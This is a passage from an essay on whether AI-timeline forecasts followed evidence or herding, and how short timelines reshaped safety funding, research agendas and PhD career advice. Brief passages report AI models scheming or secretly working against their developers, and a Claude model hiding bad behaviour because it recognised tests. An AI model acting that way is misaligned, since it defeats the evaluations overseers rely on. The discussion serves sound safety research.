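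Like METR's other critics, Naam thinks benchmark tasks are too tidy. He praised the forecasters as honest and often stunningly accurate, but argued that they should now replace their theoretical projections with the companies' data.

His findings are compatible with METR's. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked mostly at messier work at OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic had not released comparable data. So models could be improving twice as fast on tasks that are easy to check while becoming useful on open-ended projects much more slowly.

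This is still a problem for a 2027 forecast, because a company would have to prefer AI to the best human researchers for all of its research, including work that nobody can score automatically. Many people think the main thing AI lacks is research taste, which is especially hard to test with problems that have one right answer. If taste improves slowly, doubling the growth of a benchmark index may bring the date forward only a little.

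Data from real work can mislead too. As models improve, staff may give them harder tasks, which would keep success rates low even as the models' abilities grow. AI can also speed up research without completing a long project alone, as Anthropic's staff described. Forecasters would learn more by tracking success on the same kinds of real task over several years, but companies have only recently begun to publish such data.

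OpenAI released more evidence in November. On the 17th, it published safety documentation for Astra 6.2 that classified the model's capability for AI self-improvement as "High", according to therandomarchivist. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI also showed how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

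OpenAI urged other companies to publish the same data and proposed using perplexity to track how fast the industry was progressing. If the companies all tested their models on the same text, outsiders could see whether progress had sped up elsewhere as METR thinks it has at Anthropic. But perplexity would not capture improvements from reinforcement learning and better tools, so a steady trend in it would not prove that AI research as a whole was advancing steadily.

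## Did the shifts follow the evidence or other people's opinions?

Lifland and Kokotajlo revised their forecasts within five days of METR's report on Anthropic. They were responding both to evidence and to METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic had kept private. Most changes in timelines since 2017 have had similarly mixed causes, and people disagree about how much of the change was herding.

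### The charge of herding

Clarke suspected in 2022 that the community's views all came from about ten people. One worry was that people who keep hearing the same date may overestimate how much evidence they have and conclude that the community has more or less settled the question. Groups of friends may also converge on a date for no good reason.

A reply to Clarke's post gives an example. In 2018, more than a dozen people told Evan Gaensbauer that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. They believed it because smart people they trusted were saying so. Gaensbauer asked a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, and the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later, so the people who repeated the claim were right, but they counted as only one opinion because they were all relying on Hassabis.

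Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that a community can also be too quick to reject outsiders. If nobody in AI safety takes Gary Marcus seriously, people may react to his claim that current methods can't lead to AGI by expecting AGI even sooner.

Later critics were harsher. In April 2025, one described the community as a subculture whose members told one another smaller and smaller numbers. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) argued that many short timelines had no evidence behind them, only stories, improvised models and mistaken arguments. Its writer clarified that "evidence" meant the kind used in evidence-based policymaking, a stricter standard than most forecasters apply.

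A sceptic on LessWrong makes the most careful version of the charge, arguing that many people can repeat a good argument for short timelines although it isn't what convinced them. The sceptic tests this by seeing whether they can hold an interesting conversation about it. Someone who has thought it through can defend their examples when challenged and say which open questions would change their mind.

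### The case that people followed the evidence

The sceptic's opponent in that discussion replied that people normally learn from arguments they didn't invent. The opponent had taken most of their own ideas about timelines from others, but had thought about whether those ideas were true. They also considered OpenAI's o1 and o3 blatant evidence that AI companies had found a way to build systems that are superhuman at science and engineering.

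Defenders can also point to people who changed their minds against their own interests. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded a bet two years early. In 2026 another sceptic conceded a bet after seeing a score for Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote that very short timelines now seemed more likely than not. This sceptic had for a couple of months expected to lose, and said the score was not the main reason for the change of mind.

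The strongest argument that the shifts followed the evidence is that in 2025 forecasts shifted to later dates. That would not have happened in a community that only encouraged its members to shorten their timelines. However, people who follow each other's opinions can also lengthen their timelines together, so the reversal doesn't rule out herding.

### What thirty opinions are worth

Suppose each person's forecast equals the right answer plus an error, and everyone's errors are about equally large. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

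Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 30 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30 ÷ 15.5, or about 1.9.

| People | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the forecasters' errors. If individual forecasts are typically wrong by 10 years, the average of 30 independent forecasts is typically wrong by 1.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 7.2 years.

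Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI timelines, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A listener can use the formula to judge how much to trust a consensus, but a high correlation wouldn't prove that people were copying one another. Thirty people who each studied METR's graph alone would still share any mistake in it.

### Whom people say they defer to

There appears to be no published experiment or network study of how timelines pass from person to person. The closest substitute is a survey that Kokotajlo suggested and 91 forum users answered in October 2022. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone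 ranked below these four. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order only slightly.

These five people were not independent sources. Karnofsky had endorsed Cotra's model, and Cotra credited Kokotajlo and Christiano with helping to change her mind two months before the survey. Anyone who simply adopted her median moved from 2050 to 2040 when she did, without looking at any new evidence.

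The survey gives Clarke's suspicion some support, but anyone could answer it, so the respondents may not represent even the forums' users. Clarke found more variety, and more people claiming a view of their own, than expected. Those people may have overstated their independence. One commenter suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to. One user thought they had probably answered "inside view" when they were confused and had strong intuitions, picked up partly from the people around them.

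People's timelines can also depend on whom they choose to trust. Epoch AI's review of the main forecasts found that models based on how AI works, such as Cotra's, gave earlier dates than models based on comparable past events. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) makes a similar point about the advice to "defer to the experts", since a forecasting site, Yudkowsky and a typical machine-learning professor would give very different answers. Its writer had once half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that forecaster's timeline.

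A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post proposed an experiment in which researchers would ask people how likely a claim is, show them someone else's probability, and ask again. They would then compare the change with the result of multiplying the person's original odds by the other person's. Under this rule, someone at 20% (odds of 0.25) who sees 60% (odds of 1.5) should move to 27%.

Oddly, the rule implies that someone who gives an event a 20% chance should drop to 14% after hearing another person say 40%, because 40% is less than an even chance. This makes sense only if the other person started at 50% and evidence brought them down. Few people would start at 50% for AGI by a particular year, so the experimenters would also have to find out what each person believed before seeing the evidence.

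### Did deference make timelines too long?

Kokotajlo thinks herding did happen, but toward longer timelines. In a forum discussion after his 2021 thought experiment, he argued that information cascades were one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were. He said that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet or were vague about their reasons, for fear of helping someone build it, and that the public considered short timelines strange. He also cited polls attached to the thought experiment, in which timelines were notably shorter in people's independent impressions than in their all-things-considered views.

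In his polls, Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that a trillion times more computing power would have produced transformative AI by 2020, not when such AI would arrive. His own answer was 99% before taking other people's views into account and 90% after. Cotra's distribution implied an answer of about 50%, and Kokotajlo calculated that raising it to 80% would make her median date for transformative AI about ten years earlier.

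Kokotajlo rightly called the polls weak evidence. Readers were told to ignore unknown unknowns, their own biases and other people's disagreement when giving their independent impressions, so the gap between those and their overall answers partly reflects ordinary caution. They had also just finished an essay arguing for a high answer. When Kokotajlo later talked to people, he found several who answered below 80%, contrary to what the poll suggested. He lowered his overall answer from 90% to 80% because of their arguments.

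His claim that people kept quiet has better support. In a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), one participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of reaching longer timelines that suited its funders and friends.

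Kokotajlo's claim is plausible for 2021, when the best-known forecast was 2050, but it fits later years less well. By 2022 most of Cotra's friends believed in short timelines, and in 2024 Lifland shortened his timelines partly because of the people around him. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt says that deferring to others makes his median somewhat later but also raises his probability of very short timelines. He usually states something closer to his own view, to avoid starting a cascade of deference.

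### Which came first?

If people were following the evidence, they should have changed their minds after important results, not before.

| Result | Change in belief | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo overtakes the best human players, 2016–17 | MIRI's senior staff think AGI is probably closer, 2017 | Result |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Gwern argues that gains from scale will continue, 2020 | Result |
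| PaLM, April 2022 | A LessWrong user calls for a short-timelines alarm, within a week | Result |
| AI scores 50% on MATH, June 2022 | Lifland moves from about 2060 to about 2050, July 2022 | Result |
| ChatGPT, November 2022, and GPT-4, March 2023 | Machine-learning researchers' date moves from 2060 to 2047, by October 2023 | Result |
| o1, September 2024, and o3, December 2024 | Aschenbrenner predicts AGI by 2027, and Lifland moves to 2035, both mid-2024 | Belief |
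| METR's task-length trend, March 2025 | Kokotajlo's median is already about 2027, early 2024 | Belief |
| GPT-5 arrives on trend, August 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland move later, summer to November 2025 | Roughly together |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Both move about 1.5 years earlier, April 2026 | Result |
| METR's report on Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Both expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, 10 November 2026 | Result |

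New AI results usually came before the shifts in timelines, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the results caused them. By 2022 companies were releasing notable systems every few months, so almost any change of mind would have followed one of them. People can also change their minds before a result because they correctly foresee it. Aschenbrenner, for example, had argued from earlier data that letting models think for longer would bring large gains, and o1's performance later supported his argument.

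A shift in someone's forecast is more convincing when they said in advance what would change their mind. Kokotajlo did so in December 2025, and moved his forecast in April after time horizons stayed on the fast trend.

### Could people have predicted their own revisions?

A good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who is 30% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 and expects to be 40% sure next year should say 40% now. This rule applies to the probability for a fixed date, not to the median, which should drift slowly later if years pass and AGI doesn't arrive.

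Lifland's median instead moved earlier four times in a row, from about 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four going earlier would have been 1 in 16. Cotra and most of the people on FutureSearch's chart also moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, but they were all responding to many of the same events, so their moves add little to this calculation. Still, a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people had reacted too little to previous evidence.

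Slow herding would produce the same pattern. If people shift their timelines a little each time their friends do, a single piece of news can cause years of small revisions in one direction. Lifland changed his timelines partly because of new results and partly because of other people's opinions.

The run ended in 2025, when most forecasts on the chart moved later. But that December Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to shorten his timeline within one to three months, and he did so in about three. By the rule above, he should have published the earlier date straight away. He may have wanted to give the new model's output first and adjust it later, but readers who adopted his December date didn't get the earlier one he already expected to move to.

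The maker of FutureSearch's chart accepted that revisions should be unpredictable in principle, but thought everyone else's moves showed where opinion was heading, which seemed a reason to update immediately. This can be sensible if the others have seen something new. But if they reason the same way, each of them will count the others' moves as new evidence.

### Did outsiders move at the same time?

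The surveys of machine-learning researchers are useful here because most of those researchers don't take their timelines from LessWrong. They did not share MIRI's change of mind in 2017. Their timelines also hadn't changed by the time Lifland and Cotra each shortened their medians by ten years, even though PaLM and Gato were already public. The researchers' timelines became much shorter only in the following year.

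People in AI safety may have shortened their timelines before other researchers did because they were watching the results more closely, or because they were influencing one another and happened to be right about the direction. The other researchers' later shift favours the first explanation, but public warnings about AI also multiplied in 2023, so those researchers were not responding to the technology alone.

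During 2025, the Metaculus forecast date for the first general AI system moved later, then it moved about a year earlier by July 2026, much like the AI Futures Project's forecasts. But Metaculus users read the same forums, so this is weaker confirmation than the surveys.

Outsiders agree with the community more about the direction of the shift than about when AGI will arrive. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* analyses expert surveys and finds that the median expert gives full automation of labour a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Full automation is a much harder milestone than AGI, but the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Two groups can move in the same direction in response to the same evidence and still be decades apart if one started with much earlier dates.

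It is too soon for a survey to show whether outsiders moved after METR's November report.

### Did later results support the earlier moves?

Results after 2022 mostly supported the people who had shortened their timelines that year. For example, AI improved at competition mathematics sooner than most forecasters had expected. This suggests that the 2022 shift was based on more than excitement, because excitement alone should have led people to expect more progress than occurred.

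*AI 2027* did worse, predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred. This supports Kokotajlo's decision to lengthen his timelines that year. But time horizons then kept growing at the fast pace he had suspected was temporary, so his correction was probably too large.

None of these results tests a date for AGI. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who said 40% instead would deserve 2.7 times as much credit as Cotra if it arrives by then (40 ÷ 15), and Cotra would deserve 1.4 times as much credit as them if it doesn't (85 ÷ 60). Some forecasts of very early AGI can already be judged. Someone who in 2021 gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 deserves less credit than someone who gave it 2%, also by a factor of 1.4 (98 ÷ 70).

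### A verdict on each episode

| Episode | What the record favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's shift, 2017 | Unclear: some reasons were public and others private, and outsiders did not move | – |
| Early belief in scaling, 2020 | Evidence, from GPT-3 | Moderately |
| Wide use of "2050", from 2020 | Deference to Cotra and Karnofsky | Fairly strongly |
| The community's shift, 2022 | Evidence, with discussion affecting how far people moved | Fairly strongly |
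| Machine-learning researchers' shift, 2022–23 | Evidence | Strongly |
| The community's shift in 2024, before o1 | Other people's opinions, including those of insiders | Weakly |
| Readers of *AI 2027*, 2025 | Unclear: nobody surveyed them before and after | – |
| Longer timelines, 2025 | Corrected models and slower progress than predicted | Moderately |
| Shorter timelines, early 2026 | Evidence | Strongly |
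| The move to 2027, November 2026 | Evidence, much of it taken on METR's word | Moderately |

The conclusion about 2024 is weak because it depends largely on Lifland's own account, and he says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his timeline. Other people may have had better reasons they never wrote down. These conclusions also apply mainly to forecasters who publish their reasoning. Most people in the community have never published a timeline, and the only survey of whom they trust is four years old.

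## Effects on research agendas and funding

In November 2025 ARIA, a British government research funder, cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI programme, which develops mathematical ways of checking that AI systems' work is safe. It had been about to choose a team to do machine-learning research. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected AI companies' models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. He cited METR's trend and said that the last four or five leading models had all been better than he expected.

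ARIA put more effort into the mathematical tools themselves, which future AI systems could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works. He chose computer security partly because "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" meant the programme needed results sooner.

This is unusually direct evidence that a forecast changed a funding decision, because Dalrymple made the decision and gave the reason. But Dalrymple only needed to predict a few specific abilities, so someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have cancelled the same research.

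### How a timeline enters the choice of a project

Short timelines most obviously weaken the case for slow work. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Toby Ord estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a book would keep about 80% of its value. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, so on his forecast the same book would probably come too late.

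Short timelines also favour research on existing models. If AGI arrives in 2028, companies will probably build it with something like today's methods, so a safety technique that works now has a good chance of still working. By 2040 they may be using different methods. Ord pointed out that large language models did not exist nine years before he was writing.

AI might also do the research faster. Suppose a project would take a team three years, but two years from now an AI could do it in three months. Waiting for the AI would produce the result nine months sooner and leave the team free to do something else. But if the AI arrives three years late, waiting delays the result by more than two years.

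### The argument for concentrating on short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. His argument can work with lower probabilities because it also depends on leverage, or how much difference a person's work makes if AI arrives early.

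Greenblatt thinks work has more leverage if timelines are short, because fewer people are preparing for that case, the risk is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. He expects work aimed at an early arrival to stay fairly useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at a late arrival helps less if AI comes early.

A hypothetical example shows how these claims combine. A funder must choose between a project designed for AI arriving early and one for AI arriving late. Each is worth 10 points if AI arrives when the project's designers expected.

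| What the funder assumes | The early project is better if the chance of early AI is above |
|---|---|
| Each project is worthless if AI arrives at the other time | 50% |
| The early project is worth 5 points if AI comes late, and the late project 2 points if AI comes early | 38% |
| The same, but all points count double if AI comes early | 24% |

Under the last set of assumptions, a funder who shares Greenblatt's 50% forecast should choose the early project, while one who shares Ord's 20% should slightly prefer the late one, although their forecasts were for slightly different events. People who agree about leverage can therefore disagree about what to fund.

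In an interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced mix of projects.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the most detailed challenge to Greenblatt's view of leverage. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calculates the value of work to prevent an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. Forethought estimates that this future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize extreme power. The future would be worse in the 2045 scenario than in the 2035 one, because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

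On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers may well manage this, since they can start immediately. Funders probably can't, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well.

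Waiting also lets a movement grow. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. For work on other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, Forethought finds the most leverage on timelines longer than ten years. Greenblatt said this was the counterargument he had most sympathy for, but it did not persuade him. Forethought calls its note rough, and the 30–50% estimate rests on political judgements that nobody can test in advance.

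### The argument for spreading effort across dates

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He concludes that nobody should plan around a single date. He thinks governments and the public do too little to prepare for an early arrival, but that people in AI safety may be assuming one. He is not sure whether people in AI safety are doing so, because it is hard to find out what everyone is working on.

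By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, and other companies may be leading in AI. China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. A plan that depends on persuading today's executives could be useless by then, but a research field started now could be large. Ord recalled that when he first met Allan Dafoe, ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

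A LessWrong user made the related argument that poor coordination can misdirect funding even if everyone's timelines are correct. If funders each pay for the top few projects on the same list, together they will give too much money to fast projects and none to slow ones that would help in 30 years but not in 10, even though the first slow project might do more good than one more fast one.

One of Ord's readers thought the community was also failing to prepare for early AI. This reader had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if timelines were short.

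### What gained

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked what people should do if they had only two or three years. He imagined an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept safety advice only if it delays the company by three months or less. His own median estimate for when AI could replace a top researcher at such a company was 2027.

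Hobbhahn assumed there would be no scientific breakthrough in safety and no major treaty. The company would therefore have to do at least two things with roughly the methods it already had: stop anyone from stealing its model, and make sure that the first AI able to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against the company. That AI might then do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

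His top priorities were:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary use;
- monitoring models' reasoning and actions in detail;
- AI control;
- learning when and why models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals of their own;
- evaluations of what models can do and how they tend to behave;
- computer security.

Most of this is work on existing models. Hobbhahn wanted fundamental research to continue but gave it lower priority, because working out the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet" on a short timeline. He also wondered whether some researchers should stop running experiments and write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later. In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team had planned to hand over research to AI, but Hobbhahn's suggestion would change what people do while they wait for that AI.

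A commenter objected that Hobbhahn assumes governments will not act in time, so his plan leaves out work that might get them to act, such as demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to officials and drafting emergency plans. Anyone who adopts Hobbhahn's priorities because of his timeline also adopts his assumption about governments.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, also moved towards faster work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on specific safety problems that it could test on current models. The team thought AGI in two to five years was likely enough that it especially valued research that would pay off by then.

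The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour fell to zero only because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference to suppress this recognition, which raised the rate to about 8%. Interpretability was useful here even though the researchers did not understand most of what the model was doing.

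Timelines were only one cause of the change. The Google DeepMind team also said that newer models behaved in more interesting ways, so there was more to study. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into understandable parts, and was disappointed with the results. It thought quick feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away. The team would probably have changed direction even if it had expected AGI later, though perhaps with less urgency.

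### What lost

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried about how such a policy would affect basic science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they thought would work within ten years. Google DeepMind's team did not call for all ambitious research to stop, but a field can lose its basic research without anyone intending it if many teams make the same choice.

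MIRI had already moved away from theory. MIRI (2024) thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the organisation's new top priority. That judgement about research depends on timelines, but the failure of MIRI's own research push and the public's new interest in AI after ChatGPT also favoured the change.

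Nesov argued in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should not drop slow research just because they won't have time to finish it. Even a very incomplete research agenda could direct future AIs that do research towards ideas they might otherwise neglect. This is a good reason to write down unfinished theory, but it assumes that somebody will trust those AIs and give them time to work.

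Short timelines may have hurt work on human intelligence enhancement the most. Its supporters hope that more intelligent people could solve problems today's researchers can't, but the children who might benefit from genetic methods would take decades to grow up. The LessWrong sceptic who doubted that most people had thought through their short timelines has asked more than five people at or close to funders about this work. The sceptic says they all replied that it didn't matter because timelines were short.

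The sceptic complains that funders treat "short" timelines as if they settled whether to fund a project. If a project needs 20 years, a 90% chance of AGI by then leaves it a 10% chance of finishing in time. A 40% chance leaves it 60%, which makes it worth six times as much. However, the complaint rests on one advocate's recollection of private conversations, and the funders may have had other objections they didn't mention.

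The effect on slow institution-building is harder to assess. Forethought lists several kinds that are worth more if timelines are long, including outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians and a strong AI safety field in China, but does not show that funding for any of them fell.

### What the funding records show

The clearest evidence from a large funder comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that "as our AI timelines shorten" they had put more effort into finding people to start the projects they wanted, because they had not received good applications to fill many important gaps. This takes much more staff time per dollar than assessing applications, so they closed a call for proposals. Coefficient Giving has also recruited for a team named Short Timelines Special Projects.

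The organisation expected to direct about $1 billion from its main funder to AI work in 2026. Short timelines may not be the cause, since a funder can also give more because it has more money or better applicants. Measuring the shift would require a breakdown of AI safety grants by how soon the projects are expected to produce results, and there appears to be no public one.

EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, closed its Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund's managers said they closed it because they were stepping down, though the names can give the impression of a move from the distant future to the near one.

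Staff numbers are not much better as evidence of how research priorities have changed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the kind of interpretability Google DeepMind now favours. That would be 5–10% of McAleese's estimate for all technical AI safety research, but without a comparable earlier figure, it doesn't show whether this work has grown. The field also nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2025, so slow research could have lost much of its share of staff without losing any people.

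### The cost of being wrong

If AGI comes late, the AI safety community will regret not starting slow projects earlier. A ten-year project that begins in 2026 can produce results by 2036, and its funder can stop paying for it if AGI starts to look close. If the funder waits until 2030 to conclude that timelines are long, the project can't produce results before 2040. People in AI safety may also have less influence by then, because Ord expects critics to treat each predicted year that passed without AGI as proof that the warnings were false.

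If AGI comes early, people will regret having tied up money and skilled workers in work that was still years from being useful. Hobbhahn noted that some security measures take several years to develop, so a company that waits until they feel necessary will not have them in time.

People can also abandon slow projects even when their own short timelines don't justify it. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, complained in *Enough about AI timelines* that people were giving up projects that might peak in 2029 to spend months looking for faster but worse ones. Suppose a current project would do 1 unit of good this year, 2 next year and more after that, while a replacement would take six months to find and then do 1.5 units a year. If AGI arrives after two years, the current project will have done 3 units of good and the replacement only 2.25.

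In mid-2025 a LessWrong user proposed that if the world still felt much the same in 2028, people should pause and ask whether their focus on doom was a mistake. The user thought that some of the alarm came from personal distress, and that two decades of frightening people into action had caused burnout. The user also expected believers to explain away a quiet 2028 by saying that the warnings had worked, and wanted people to decide beforehand what they would count as evidence.

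Other users objected to the date. One said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so those people already expected 2028 to be ordinary. The proposer had not known this. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow substantially by around 2030. A third thought it was backwards to sprint now and relax in 2028, since people should work hardest as AGI gets close.

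A few years without AGI could even make it look closer. In the forecast Ord quoted in March 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance that it would do so during the next. If the current term passes without it, the chance for the next rises to 49% (35 ÷ 72). But he and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If none has appeared by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, that will be much stronger evidence against their view than an uneventful 2028 would have been against the forecasts most people held when the proposal appeared.

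## Career and education advice, 2022 to 2026

A student has to choose between starting work now and spending five years on a doctorate, whereas a funder can back fast and slow projects at the same time. Many people who want to work on AI safety take advice on this choice from 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd co-founded.

Early guidance from the charity 80,000 Hours covered both slow and fast routes into AI work. In 2017 the charity published a review of machine-learning doctorates, and in 2018 it published a Google Brain engineer's guide to entering the field. Its *AI safety researcher career review* included the example of Daniel Ziegler, who had dropped out of a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford.

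For people who wanted to lead research, though, the 80,000 Hours guide *AI safety technical research* called a doctorate practically the default, because the vast majority of research leads had one. The charity shared the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2023. The guide estimated that a doctorate takes four to six years, and warned that applicants might first need a year or two as a research assistant.

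According to the guide, it was plausible that AI would transform society by the end of the 2030s, but whether to do a doctorate didn't depend much on timelines. How well a doctorate suited the person mattered more, and students could do useful research along the way and drop out if AI seemed to be arriving sooner. The end-of-2030s date made this advice easier to give, because someone who started in 2023 and took the longest route would finish in 2031, with most of the decade left.

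### How much does a delay cost?

Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, had already tried to estimate how much a PhD's delay reduces the value of a career in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). Lawsen started from a Metaculus question with a median date of July 2027. Forecasters gave a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, already existed, and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. If work after AGI is worthless, Lawsen reasoned, a career that starts six years late keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the PhD is worth the delay if it slightly more than doubles the person's impact.

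This favors the doctorate, because it counts a career as intact if it starts at any time before AGI, even if that leaves only a year to use the training.

In a hypothetical example, each year of untrained work is worth 1 unit and each year of work after a five-year doctorate is worth 3 units, until transformative AI arrives in T years. Starting work now is worth T units and doing the doctorate first is worth 3 × (T − 5), so the doctorate is worth more if T is greater than 7.5.

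If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 3 years or in 20, starting now is worth either 3 units or 20, an average of 11.5. The doctorate is worth either nothing or 45, an average of 22.5. The doctorate is therefore by far the better choice, despite an even chance of being useless, and would remain better until the chance of the three-year case passed 89%.

Greenblatt's leverage argument, that work counts for more if AI comes early, could reverse this result. The doctorate loses 3 units if AI comes in 3 years and gains 25 if it comes in 20. For the result to reverse, a year's work in the three-year case would have to be worth more than about 8 times a year's work in the 20-year case.

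Replying to Lawsen, Todd gave another reason to hurry. He thought the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. A year spent building the community is therefore worth 10–20% more for each year sooner that it happens. Applying that to every year in the example, with even odds on 3 and 20 years, makes a large difference:

| Extra value of doing a year's work one year sooner | Start now | Doctorate |
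|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 3.4 |

At about 15% the two options are equal. Two advisers with identical timelines could therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about how fast the field will grow.

Todd's growth figures apply to community-building. For research, he argued that some steps have to wait for others, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten. Lawsen replied that some work becomes more valuable later, because researchers will know more about what AGI looks like just before it arrives, and because a field full of beginners needs experienced people to direct them. Todd agreed that he should have mentioned this.

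The example also leaves out any useful work during the doctorate. If the student produces half a unit a year, the break-even date falls from 7.5 years to 6.25. With some warning that AI is about to arrive, a student could also drop out after two years and work for the third. A doctorate may remain useful as a credential after the forecast date, especially if people are still doing research.

This comparison omits learning on the job, which strengthens the case for starting work. If five years of experience raise an untrained person's output to 2 units a year, the doctorate leads to more total output only if transformative AI is more than ten years away.

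### Arguments about doctorates that don't need a date

Some arguments against a doctorate would apply even if AGI were 50 years away. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety, argues that most academic papers have no effect outside academia. Doctoral students often work alone and wait months to learn whether a project succeeded. They may also spend years on a problem that matters little to the companies building AI.

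The writer adds that AI safety employers care more about good work than degrees, and that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Their careers show that a doctorate isn't essential, but not how many others tried the same route and failed.

The essay also gives reasons to do a doctorate. Students can try out their own ideas and learn to judge which are good. This is harder if a manager chooses the project. Jobs in AI safety are competitive, and a doctoral place may be easier to get. For people who need a visa, several years of stable employment can matter a lot. One commenter thought a doctorate was the easiest way for a new researcher to get funding, and objected to effective altruists encouraging researchers to leave.

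Tristan Cook, replying to Lawsen, raised another objection, about the field as a whole. He accepted that personal fit was important but thought shorter timelines should raise the standard of fit people require before they start a doctorate. The right number of doctoral students could fall even if most individuals should ignore small changes in the forecast. Lawsen doubted that a community should decide how many people each path needs and then allocate them.

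### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

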